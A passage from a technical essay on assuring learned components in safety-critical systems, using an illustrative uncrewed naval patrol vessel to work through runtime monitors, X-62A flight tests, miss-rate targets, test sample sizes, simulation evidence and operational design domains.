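Advisory use helps only if a person has time to act and is fit to do so. Airliners carry a system that warns the pilot of nearby traffic and recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot then flies. Some fighters have automatic ground-collision avoidance, which takes control when it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that hard manoeuvres can leave a fighter pilot disoriented or unconscious, and unable to follow advice. The operator ashore would be fit to act, but 4 seconds is hardly enough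 time to notice a skiff in glare.

Singletary and colleagues also tested a hard limit in flight. In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew their software on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing experimental flight controls. The software limited commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more. The command stayed within the limit, but the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model assumed. A slightly lower limit would allow for this overshoot, but it would not stop a permitted command that is wrong, such as an order to sail at normal speed towards a skiff.

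### The last moment for a backup

A backup has to take over while it can still work. Singletary and colleagues calculate this moment by predicting, many times during a flight, what would happen if the backup started now. Let h be the margin to a safety limit. The quantity that matters is

m = the smallest value of h while the backup runs

If m is positive, the backup can still keep the system within the limit. The full method also requires the backup to finish in a state where the system can remain safe.

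For the example vessel, let h be the distance to a drifting skiff minus 100 metres, and let the backup be an emergency stop. At 8 metres a second, the vessel needs about 135 metres to stop. If the skiff is 300 metres ahead, m is 65 metres. At 235 metres, m is zero, and the vessel must start its emergency stop by then to stay 100 metres away.

Many systems switch completely to the backup when they reach such a limit. Singletary and colleagues instead blend the two commands as the limit approaches:

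command = (1 − λ) × normal command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β determines how early the backup begins to have a significant influence on the vessel's command. With an illustrative β of 0.02 per metre, the backup would supply 27 per cent of the command at 300 metres, 74 per cent at 250 and all of it at 235.

On the X-62A, the backup was a level 180-degree turn. Over 14 test points in five flights, pilots tried to break through a height limit or cross a boundary on the map, and the software kept the aircraft on the safe side each time. But the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, and the software began to intervene relatively far from the height floor. A stronger blend would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

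The mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, so the flights were a useful check on it. However, the software supervised a human pilot, so the flights are only indirect evidence about learned agents. Singletary also heads a company that develops this kind of software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural-network controller on a model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

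### Adelard's argument for a monitor

One of Adelard's templates covers a learned sensor with a safety monitor. It has separate claims about the sensor, the "guards" that check for danger, and the recovery action. Bloomfield and colleagues put most of the reasoning under a further claim, that the three together make the system safe enough. They keep machine learning out of the guards, which need more assurance than the sensor.

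The team must first show that a monitor is feasible. This requires a region of operation that is both safe and useful, and that engineers can describe in terms easier to assure than the learned component. "At least 100 metres from other craft" is such a description. A rule for checking whether a patch of pixels is a skiff would not be, because engineers who could write that rule would not need the detector.

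**The monitor detects the danger.** Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks the conditions, perhaps with a light sensor that detects dusk. Some environment guards also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A health guard examines the model, for example by altering an image slightly and checking whether the answer changes. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against set bounds, so it could reject a report of a rowing boat doing 60 knots. All three could pass a detector that consistently reports an empty sea when a skiff is ahead. The radar monitor is more useful here because it looks for the skiff instead of checking the detector.

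**It acts in time.** Suppose the radar first picks up a wooden skiff at 120 metres. This would count as a detection in a test of the radar alone, but it should count as a miss in the safety argument if the vessel is travelling at 8 metres a second, because it could not stop in that distance. At 3 metres a second, the vessel could stop 97 metres from the skiff, which breaks the 100-metre rule but avoids a collision. Software delays matter too, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest simplifying guards that take too long to run their checks.

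**The monitor is independent.** A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as a fault in a shared part, defeats several protections at once. If the planner and the monitor use the same compass, a compass fault could send the vessel off course and also switch off the monitor's speed limit for low sun. Separate computers and different types of input data help, although two sensors with no shared parts may still perform poorly in the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept some dependence if the team justifies it and allows for it when calculating confidence.

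**A guard must not create new hazards.** To recover, the vessel might change course, slow down, halt temporarily or return to base. If all the sensors fail, a simple strategy is to slow down and stop. Any of these actions can be unsafe in a particular place, so the team has to analyse the guards together with the wider system. An attacker might also trigger a guard on purpose to take the vessel out of service.

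The template does not cover what adversaries might do or how a person takes over when the monitor fails, and leaves both to other parts of the safety case. The project therefore cannot use a finished monitor argument as evidence that the operator ashore is an adequate last defence.

### What happens when both sensors miss

A short calculation shows why independence matters so much. All the figures for the vessel are illustrative. When the detector misses a boat on a collision course, a collision follows only if the monitor also misses it and the other boat fails to avoid the vessel:

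share of misses that end in collision = share the monitor also misses × share of those boats that fail to avoid

If the monitor misses 5 per cent of the boats that the detector missed, and the other boat fails to avoid a collision in 20 per cent of those cases, then 1 per cent of the detector's misses end in collision. If both sensors tend to miss the same low wooden boats, so that the monitor misses 50 per cent of the boats that the detector missed, the figure rises to 10 per cent, even though the detector and the rule for avoiding collisions have not changed.

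The 5 per cent has to be a share of the boats that the detector missed. A radar manufacturer would more naturally report a share of all boats, which can be far lower. In the earlier test set of 10,000 boats, the detector missed 60 of 100 low skiffs and 50 of 9,900 ordinary boats, or 1.1 per cent overall. If the skiffs are wooden, and the radar misses half of them and 1 per cent of the other boats, it misses about 1.5 per cent of all boats. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that fewer than two boats in the whole set would be missed by both sensors.

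The radar is likely to miss about 30 of the 60 skiffs and perhaps one of the 50 ordinary boats that the detector missed, even if glare has no effect on it. That is about 28 per cent of the detector's misses, and nearly 19 times the number given by multiplying the average miss rates.

Bloomfield and colleagues give an example with two cameras, each of which misses 15 per cent of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2 per cent of the time, but if they always fail on the same vehicles, the figure is still 15 per cent. Similarly, a majority vote among five sensors that are each right 90 per cent of the time is right about 99 per cent of the time, but only if their errors are independent. If all five learned from the same incomplete data, they may all overlook the same kind of object.

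The 20 per cent chance that the other boat fails to avoid the vessel can change for the same reason. A low skiff with a dead engine is hard for both sensors to detect and cannot move out of the way. If 60 per cent of the boats that both sensors miss fail to avoid the vessel, the 10 per cent rises to 30 per cent.

The team can measure the dependence by putting low wooden boats in front of both sensors together and recording which boats both miss, then look for a protection that works on those boats. A thermal camera that missed 40 per cent of them would cut the 10 per cent figure to 4 per cent. The navy could also give fishermen free radar reflectors, which would make their boats much easier for the existing monitor to detect. The safety case could not assume that every boat had a reflector, because smugglers would presumably not use them.

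### False interventions

The team could also make the monitor more sensitive to weak echoes, but waves produce those too. Suppose the monitor causes 5 unnecessary stops of 4 minutes each in an eight-hour patrol, which takes up 20 minutes, or about 4 per cent of the patrol. At a higher sensitivity, the monitor misses 30 per cent of the difficult boats instead of 50, so the share of misses that end in collision falls from 10 per cent to 6. But if unnecessary stops rise to 60, the vessel is stationary for half its patrol.

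Losing patrol time may lead to deaths. In the earlier calculation, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack, patrols prevented 0.01 deaths a year and the vessel caused 0.002. If protection is proportional to time on patrol, losing half of that time would result in 0.005 more deaths a year. The extra sensitivity could prevent at most the 0.002 deaths the vessel was expected to cause, so it would do more harm than good.

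False interventions also carry direct risks. A vessel that stops without warning may surprise the crew of the boat behind it, and an operator who has seen 50 pointless stops may switch the monitor off. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough as possible causes of unsafe behaviour, and recommend analysing the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

The monitor could instead wait for three successive echoes before it stops the vessel. If the radar turns once every 2.5 seconds, this adds 5 seconds, and the vessel covers another 40 metres at normal speed. That delay may be acceptable for a ferry first detected at two kilometres but not for a skiff first detected at 120 metres. A graded response is probably better. The vessel could slow to 3 metres a second after one weak echo and stop if the echo persists. A false echo would then delay the vessel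 less, and the vessel would still respond immediately to a real skiff.

A project can measure how often its monitor intervenes unnecessarily only by recording ordinary patrols. The September 2024 X-62A flights could not provide this rate, because the pilots were trying to break the limits and the software was supposed to intervene.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A, protected by an older system of "safety trips". According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, engineers first proved the trips in the late 1990s and did not change them for the AI. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The pilot can also disengage the AI independently.

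Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The tests could be low risk even with unproven agents because safety depended mainly on the trips, the pilots and the test conditions.

Those conditions can be narrow. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for this kind of test, assumes clear weather, an altitude range that rules out hitting the ground, and scenarios that the team has planned and simulated beforehand.

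According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents flew 12 test flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. An official on one of the two programmes involved said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. By September 2023, agents from the other programme, Air Combat Evolution, were flying practice dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. The Air Force's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), puts the programme's total at 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the pilots never had to take over during the test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety,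 Building for CCA Applications* instead places the 21 flights before the dogfights.

This record supports the claim that the Air Force could test learned agents safely under those conditions, which a DARPA official said was the purpose. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were safe. Even if the pilot had to take over on one flight in 20 on average, there would be about a one-in-three chance of 21 flights without a takeover. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not test a single fixed version.

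Kohler's statement about the safety switch doesn't include a count of automatic trips, so readers can't tell whether the agents stayed well within the limits or the safety system had to intervene. The dogfight results are classified, which also makes it hard to judge how much the safety limits reduced performance. The agents consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, but these had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such rules before the live flights.

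The X-62A has since flown harder tasks. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its agents had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres over more than 100 test points. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that the company did not make clear how many flights this took, and that the aircraft still carries pilots who can disengage the AI.

Another gap was the lack of real sensor data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not combine its agents with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In tests in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company calls the intercepts successful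 but does not report how often a pilot or a safety trip intervened. In the same month, the school tested enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The announcement gives no figure for how often the rules intervened.

The example vessel could copy only part of this arrangement. It has no safety pilot on board to take control after a trip, and a stop may leave it drifting towards the ferry channel. An aircraft's instruments can measure g or altitude directly, whereas the vessel's monitor has to find the other boat by radar before it can calculate a distance. The monitor's ability to protect a low wooden skiff is therefore limited by how well the radar can detect it, so the detector still needs a demanding performance target of its own.

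## Performance targets and the evidence needed to meet them

A target for the boat detector has to come from the accidents that the navy wants to prevent, so the navy starts with a tolerable collision rate and works back to the share of boats that the detector may miss. An instruction to find as many boats as possible would give testers no pass mark, and a target of 99 per cent could be far too low or needlessly high, depending on what happens after a miss. The harbour figures below are all illustrative.

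For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority requires clear performance targets for AI components in their operating context. Developers must show that the components meet these targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

### From a collision rate to a miss rate

Suppose the navy can tolerate one collision in a million hours at sea. At 4,000 hours of patrol a year, that is one collision every 250 years. If half of all collisions kill someone, it also gives the 0.002 deaths a year used earlier. The vessel meets a boat on a collision course 0.1 times an hour, and 1 per cent of the detector's misses end in a collision, as in the earlier case where the radar catches most of the boats that the detector misses. Then

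collision rate = encounters per hour × probability of a miss × chance that a miss ends in a collision

so the highest acceptable probability of a miss is

p = 0.000001 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.001

The detector may miss one encounter in 1,000. A miss means that the detector does not report the boat early enough for the planner to avoid it.

This target applies to one vessel in one harbour. The limit would be 0.0001 either in a harbour with ten times the traffic or if the radar tended to miss the same boats as the detector, so that 10 per cent of misses ended in a collision. A fleet of 50 vessels that all met the original target would average one collision every five years, so the navy has to decide whether it is setting a rate for each vessel or for the fleet. Excursions use up part of the same allowance. Even if a vessel meets the target, ALARP still requires the navy to make any further improvement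 that is reasonably practicable.

### How many encounters without a miss

If encounters are independent and the detector misses each with probability p, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want n to be large enough that a detector at the limit would be unlikely to get through. For a confidence level C, they need (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

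At 95 per cent confidence and a limit of 0.001, n is 2,995. The table shows how n changes. The row for 0.0025 applies if the navy adds a thermal camera that cuts the share of misses ending in a collision from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

| Highest acceptable miss probability | Confidence | Encounters without a miss | Approximate hours at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 95% | 1,197 | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 2,995 | 30,000 |
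| 0.001 | 99% | 4,603 | 46,000 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 29,956 | 300,000 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of failure-free test hours needed (n) is roughly 3 divided by the maximum allowed probability of failure per hour (p), so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times the testing. A single vessel would take seven and a half years to log 30,000 hours and 75 years to log 300,000.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that a detector that misses at least one boat in 1,000 on average has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that a detector that passes is good enough also depends on what the team knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

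Even a detector that misses only one boat in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of failing the trial by missing at least one boat in 2,995 encounters. The team could instead plan for about 4,740 encounters and allow one miss, which would raise that detector's chance of passing from 74 per cent to 92. It has to choose the rule before the trial starts, because a team that keeps extending the trial until the figures look acceptable will pass too many bad detectors. If the contractor retrains the detector after a miss, the encounters already logged no longer count in full, because they come from an earlier version.

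The navy could hire local skippers to approach the vessel ten times an hour instead of waiting for boats to turn up. This would complete 2,995 encounters in about 300 hours. However, the mix of boats, light and waves would have to resemble the harbour's, and encounters staged this quickly are unlikely to be independent.

### Tests that resemble each other

Ten approaches by the same skiff on the same morning share the same hull, sun angle and sea state. If the detector finds the skiff once, it will probably find it the other nine times, so these approaches provide less evidence than ten approaches by different boats on different days.

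Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If tests come in groups of m, and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the team multiplies the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 10 with ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the team would need about 5,700 encounters instead of 2,995. If ρ were 1, each group would count as a single encounter and the team would need nearly 30,000.

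Making the groups larger soon adds little evidence. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand approaches by one skiff in one morning count as fewer than 10 independent encounters. A trial budget is therefore better spent on more boats and days than on more approaches by the same boat on the same day.

The correction is approximate because it comes from estimating averages rather than from tests with no failures. The team also cannot measure ρ from misses if the detector misses no boats. It could instead record the distance at which the detector first reports each boat and check how similar those distances are within a group, although misses may cluster differently.

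### Why accuracy per image is a different measure

Developers usually score a detector image by image, but an encounter contains many images. Suppose testers film 1,000 skiffs and take 10 images of each. A detector that misses one image of every skiff still finds every skiff, and it scores 90 per cent, the same as a detector that misses all 10 images of 100 skiffs. With the second detector, the vessel may collide with any of those 100.

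*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a performance target for a neural network from a safety limit for an aircraft system. The network detects No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing airliner, and the system warns the crew as they approach one. The derivation starts from a limit of one failure in 1,000 flight hours, a standard figure for failures with minor effects. It then uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to calculate the sign detector's share of that limit, which is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

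The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6. It therefore fails if there are 7 or more misses. If q is the probability of a miss in each image and the images are independent, then

probability of failure = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of N(i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(12 − i)

where N(i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The system just meets its limit when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. A network that is right only 90 per cent of the time could thus support a system that almost never fails.

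The calculation depends heavily on images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not. If glare hid one sign in ten throughout the approach, the miss rate per image could still be 0.1, but the system would fail on one approach in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai defends the assumption for setting requirements because random failures lie between the best and worst possible behaviour, but does not allow developers to use it when they check the finished system. The defence is not very convincing, since the network in the glare example would meet the requirement for images and badly fail the one for taxi operations. Developers have to verify both requirements, and by the zero-failure formula, the one for taxi operations would need nearly 15,000 independent operations without a failure at 95 per cent confidence.

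Pai also derives a minimum sample of 26,393 independent images from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a cautious sample size whatever the distribution of the data. With that many images, the chance that the measured error rate is wrong by more than 0.012 is at most 1 in 1,000. This sample size is not comparable with the 2,995 encounters because it concerns the error rate per image. The method also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the present requirements too optimistic.

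The example vessel's team should therefore score whole encounters. It can still use a target for individual images during development, when it needs quick results, but the safety case should depend on the encounter scores.

### Weighting failures by how often they matter

A test set rarely matches the mix of conditions in service. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a reliability model that corrects for this mismatch. Dstl supported the work, and two of its staff were co-authors.

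The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, analysts estimate w, the share of inputs in service that will fall there, and λ, the fraction of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong. Then

failure rate per input = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

This has the same form as the overall miss rate at the start, but analysts estimate each λ by testing many slightly altered inputs within the cell, so the result reflects the model's behaviour near each known example as well as on it. Cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.

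In a demonstration with points on a square, Dong and colleagues used 62,500 cells. The unweighted average failure rate across the cells was 0.30 per cent. The weighted rate was 0.49 per cent, because the model made most of its mistakes where inputs were most common. The published upper bound, at 97.5 per cent confidence, is slightly above that estimate. Putting the published variance into the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88 per cent, so either the table lists standard deviations as variances or the published bound is too low.

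Images have too many possible cells to examine, so the method compresses them into a few numbers and samples cells from that compressed form. Dong and colleagues applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, and used HAZOP and a fault tree to link a wrong classification to the loss of a safe distance. They also tried it on a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Training that robot's detector to resist small image changes cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability results showed that such training can do more harm than good.

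The model rests on seven stated assumptions, and three would cause particular trouble in the harbour:

- The data represent actual use. Dong and colleagues accept that this often fails, because developers deliberately balance their training data.
- Where a cell contains no labelled examples, the model's own majority answer counts as correct. If the boat detector always took a home-made raft for a wave, the method could record that cell as almost faultless. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest that people label some of these cells.
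- Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent, which makes the arithmetic manageable but is hard to justify.

The method also gives a failure rate per input, which the team would still have to convert into a rate per encounter.

Weighting by frequency is not enough for a safety target, because some misses are much more dangerous than others. Suppose one encounter in ten is with a low wooden skiff in bright sun, which gives the 40 a year in the hazard log. If the detector found every other boat, the average target of 0.001 would allow it to miss 1 per cent of these skiffs. For these skiffs, however, 30 per cent of the detector's misses end in a collision, as calculated earlier. To keep within one collision in a million hours, the detector's miss probability for these skiffs can be at most

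0.000001 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.00033

or one in 3,000. That is 30 times stricter than the average target implies, and the team would need about 9,000 skiff encounters without a miss to demonstrate it. Adding the thermal camera would relax the limit to one in 1,200 and the test to about 3,600 encounters. At this point, improving the other protections is probably a better use of money than more testing of the detector.

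### A naval collision-avoidance example

When testing alone cannot provide enough evidence, engineers also rely on evidence about how developers built the component. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) proposes a way to organise that evidence for uncrewed vessels. It builds on IEC 61508, an international standard in which hazard analysis sets a safety target, and a stricter target requires more evidence. Because IEC 61508 was meant mainly for deterministic systems, the paper adds IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI.

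The technical report sorts AI by its role and by how well existing methods can deal with it. Level A1 AI can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, while level A2 AI cannot. Class 1 AI fits existing standards, Class 2 needs additional methods, and Class 3 has no adequate methods yet.

Their hypothetical vessel closely resembles the example vessel. It uses cameras and a deep neural network to identify objects, does not learn in service, and has other inputs such as radar for redundancy. Barker and colleagues place the network in Class 2 and, when the vessel is fully autonomous, at level A1. They then work through one desirable property, "specifiability", which concerns how well developers can state what the network has to learn. The acceptance criteria cover:

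- the amount of data, object classes, weather, locations and backgrounds
- the quality of the labels
- the use of independent annotators and random checks on their work.

These are sensible things to check, and Barker and colleagues describe them as quantitative, but their example has no failure rate, numerical target or test result. A team could therefore cover every heading with either 500 or 50,000 pictures of skiffs. The Class 2 rating also relies partly on redundancy, which is weakest for wooden skiffs that the radar cannot detect.

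Their proposal to introduce autonomy in stages is more useful here. A vessel starts with close human control in a well-defined area, and its operators relax the limits as evidence accumulates. In the harbour, the operator could approve every manoeuvre at first while the navy records how the detector performs. Ten vessels, each operating 4,000 hours a year, would log 30,000 hours in nine months.

Those hours count as evidence only if somebody knows which boats the detector missed. If it fails to report a skiff and the skiff passes safely, the vessel's log has no record of the miss. The navy would need people to review the video or watch from the harbour wall, and preferably both, since video reviewers may overlook the same skiff in the same glare.

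### Simulation and synthetic pictures

A simulator could run 2,995 encounters in an afternoon, but the result would be an upper limit on the detector's miss rate for simulated boats. To draw conclusions about real boats, the team has to show how closely the miss rates for simulated and real boats agree.

Testers can measure this by running the same scenes in both. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do so for robot arms that handle objects. They use the pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

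estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the pairs

The correction matters because confidence limits based on simulation alone can be biased. With the correction, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials for similar limits on average performance. In one case, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation gave no benefit. Even if the same saving applied in the harbour, at least 22,500 of the 30,000 hours would still be needed.

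Savings can be much larger when the simulator is very good. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method. With n paired tests, k further simulated tests and a correlation r between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate falls to a fraction

1 − r² × k / (k + n)

of its value with the real tests alone. For an automated car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, r was 0.995. The 138 paired tests, with 781 simulated ones, gave as precise an average as 807 real tests would have. For a four-legged robot, r was only 0.07 and simulation saved almost nothing. A learned correction raised r to 0.62, but fitting it used up 50 of the 200 real runs, so the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

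Both methods estimate averages, whereas the detector's target concerns rare misses. If the detector misses one boat in 1,000, there is an 87 per cent chance that 138 real encounters contain no misses, in which case they could not show whether the simulator predicts misses. The team could compare the simulated and real distances at which the detector first reports a boat, since every successful encounter provides one. This would test the simulator well in ordinary conditions, but it might reveal little about a skiff that the detector never reports. Luo and colleagues warn that an average may hide safety problems and that testers often collect unusual scenes on purpose, which breaks the method's assumption of independent, representative samples.

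Simulated images have a clearer use in training. *Neptune-X* (2025) and *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) both describe a shortage of labelled images of boats and waterways. *Neptune-X* reports that generated scenes improved detection, especially in conditions that the existing data covered poorly. *ASVSim* provides a simulator with realistic water, a container ship and a fishing boat, to which researchers can add their own models. It supports the use of generated data by citing earlier work in which synthetic images improved detection on real ones.

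Better training may reduce the number of real skiffs that the detector misses, but only tests on real skiffs can show that it has. The team should be especially wary of testing on pictures from the same generator that supplied the training data. The detector may have learned how that software draws a wooden hull against the sun, and might score very well without being able to recognise a real hull.

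Simulation can also help the team find failures, even where it cannot measure their rate. The team can simulate thousands of combinations of sun angle, wave height and hull colour, then stage the worst ones at sea. Dong and colleagues set three conditions for relying on simulation: developers can justify its realism, it covers enough scenarios, and some real tests check it.

### Comparison with the system replaced

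A project could avoid choosing an absolute accident rate by showing that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. The Military Aviation Authority allows for this where AI replaces or complements existing software or human decisions. The project must first consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, a target of "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) may be appropriate. According to Dong and colleagues, French law applies the same principle to railways.

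The example vessel could be compared with a crewed patrol boat, a remotely controlled boat or an older uncrewed boat that uses only radar, and each would set a very different standard. Even "a human lookout" is vague, since someone fresh on watch at noon will see more than someone at the end of a night shift. Matching a tired lookout would prove little, given how much operators missed in the CCTV study mentioned earlier.

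The crewed boats and the new vessel also have to be compared under matching conditions. Crewed boats may stay in port in bad weather or slow down near the moorings, and their accident rate reflects those choices. Even at the same collision rate per hour, a new vessel that patrols 4,000 hours a year would be expected to have four times as many collisions as a crewed boat that patrolled 1,000.

Good baseline data are rare. For underwater inspection, Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers or remote operators, but found that a lack of statistics on human performance could prevent this. They urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting these statistics. Accident records may not be enough. If the navy's crewed boats had no collisions in 10,000 hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on their collision rate would still be about 300 in a million hours, 300 times the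 target for the new vessel. Having lookouts and the detector watch for the same boats and comparing what they miss would be more informative.

One system can fail in a more dangerous pattern than another with the same average miss rate. In the table, a lookout and the detector each miss 10 boats in 10,000 encounters. The radar monitor backs up both. The shares of misses that end in collision are calculated from the earlier figures for the radar and for boats that fail to get out of the way.

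| | Encounters | Share of misses that end in collision | Lookout's misses | Detector's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boats | 9,000 | 0.2% | 9 | 0 |
| Low wooden skiffs in bright sun | 1,000 | 30% | 1 | 10 |
| Expected collisions | | | 0.3 | 3 |

The detector would cause more than nine times as many collisions at the same average miss rate. Comparing collisions instead of misses would expose this difference, but not others. A lookout's lapses tend to vary from day to day and from person to person, whereas a frozen detector may miss the same skiff every sunny morning. If the navy bought 50 vessels with the same detector, all 50 would have this weakness. The detector may also make mistakes that a lookout rarely would, such as mistaking a wave for an obstacle and making the vessel swerve.

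Comparing risk "globally" can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose a crewed boat causes 0.003 deaths a year among its crew and 0.001 among fishermen. An uncrewed vessel that caused 0.003 deaths a year among fishermen would triple the risk to them, but total deaths would fall by a quarter because it has no crew. The navy should therefore compare the risk to each group, and the risk for each important type of boat and condition, as well as the total. It should also look separately for failures that the old system never had.

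Even then, being as safe as the old system would not show that the remaining risk was ALARP.

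## Operation outside the intended design domain

The target of one miss in 1,000 encounters comes from the collision rate the navy can tolerate, and the trials that support it take place inside the operational design domain (ODD). But the collision rate covers every hour at sea, including hours in fog or after sunset, so each excursion outside the ODD adds risk the trials did not measure. All figures for the vessel below are illustrative.

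### Writing the domain down

An ODD can easily contain too much detail or too little. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue against listing everything a system could meet, because most entries would have no effect on safety and the list would become too large to analyse. They suggest starting with a rough description of the weather, light and objects, then adding detail when a safety analysis or design decision shows that it matters. For the example vessel, "moisture" is enough until the team chooses a camera. The team then has to ask whether rain will leave drops on the lens, and the ODD may need a limit on rainfall.

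An ODD with too little detail can hide a hazard. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose ODD lists "doors" but whose laser sensor may be unable to detect a glass one. Similarly, the boat detector's ODD covers boats between 3 and 15 metres long but doesn't specify their material, which largely determines whether the radar can help.

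### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can usually set a range for each condition in an operational design domain (ODD), but it is harder for them to specify which combinations are acceptable. An ODD that allows waves of up to one metre and strong glare also allows both at once, even if nobody has tested the detector with both. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the ODD from recorded conditions instead of expert-set ranges.

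In their method, each record that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor. A new set of conditions has an affinity to each anchor, which falls with distance. In the simplest case,

aᵢ = e^(−dᵢ² / 2s²)

where dᵢ is the distance to anchor i and s determines how far the anchor's influence reaches. The overall affinity is

a = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

and the conditions count as inside the ODD if a reaches a threshold.

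Suppose the team scales wave height and glare from 0 to 1, sets s to 0.3, and has two anchors: a calm morning with strong glare (0.2, 0.9) and a rough morning with little glare (0.9, 0.2). A rough morning with strong glare (0.9, 0.9) is 0.7 from each anchor, so its overall affinity is 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, it falls outside the ODD, although the records include waves that high and glare that strong on separate days.

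The team sets the threshold using held-back records and a "false-exclusion budget", the share of good conditions it is willing to leave out. If the team also has records of conditions that do not belong, the method reduces the reach of the most influential anchors until it excludes those records. The result does not depend on the order of the records, so a reviewer can reproduce it.

For safety, wrongly including a condition is worse than wrongly excluding one, but the budget limits only wrong exclusions, so the choice of anchors is especially important. Patrol records show where the vessel has been but not whether its detector works there. Since the Ministry of Defence ties the approved ODD to demonstrated performance, an anchor should be a condition in which testers have compared the detector's reports with the boats actually present.

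### Comparing the domain with the harbour

The navy can now compare the ODD with records of the harbour's weather and traffic. The Ministry of Defence requires robotic systems bought from the civil sector to undergo tests that reveal any drop in performance under military conditions. The table shows a possible result for the example vessel, assuming that the categories do not overlap.

| Reason the encounter is outside the ODD | Share of all encounters | Direct check |
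|---|---|---|
| The patrol continues after sunset | 0.8% | Clock and light sensor |
| Visibility is below two kilometres | 0.5% | Visibility sensor |
| Waves are more than one metre high | 0.4% | Motion sensor in the hull |
| The other boat is less than three metres long | 0.3% | None |

In total, 2 per cent of encounters fall outside the ODD. If the detector misses 5 per cent of boats there and just meets its target elsewhere, the overall probability of a miss is

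0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198

This is almost twice the target, and slightly more than half of the misses come from 2 per cent of the encounters. The 5 per cent is the least reliable number in the sum, because the good evidence does not extend beyond the ODD.

The effect on collisions could be larger still, because after dark a skipper may not see the vessel in time to avoid it. If 3 per cent of misses outside the ODD end in a collision, instead of 1 per cent, the vessel would have about four collisions per million hours, four times the tolerable rate.

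### Accidents, adversaries and orders

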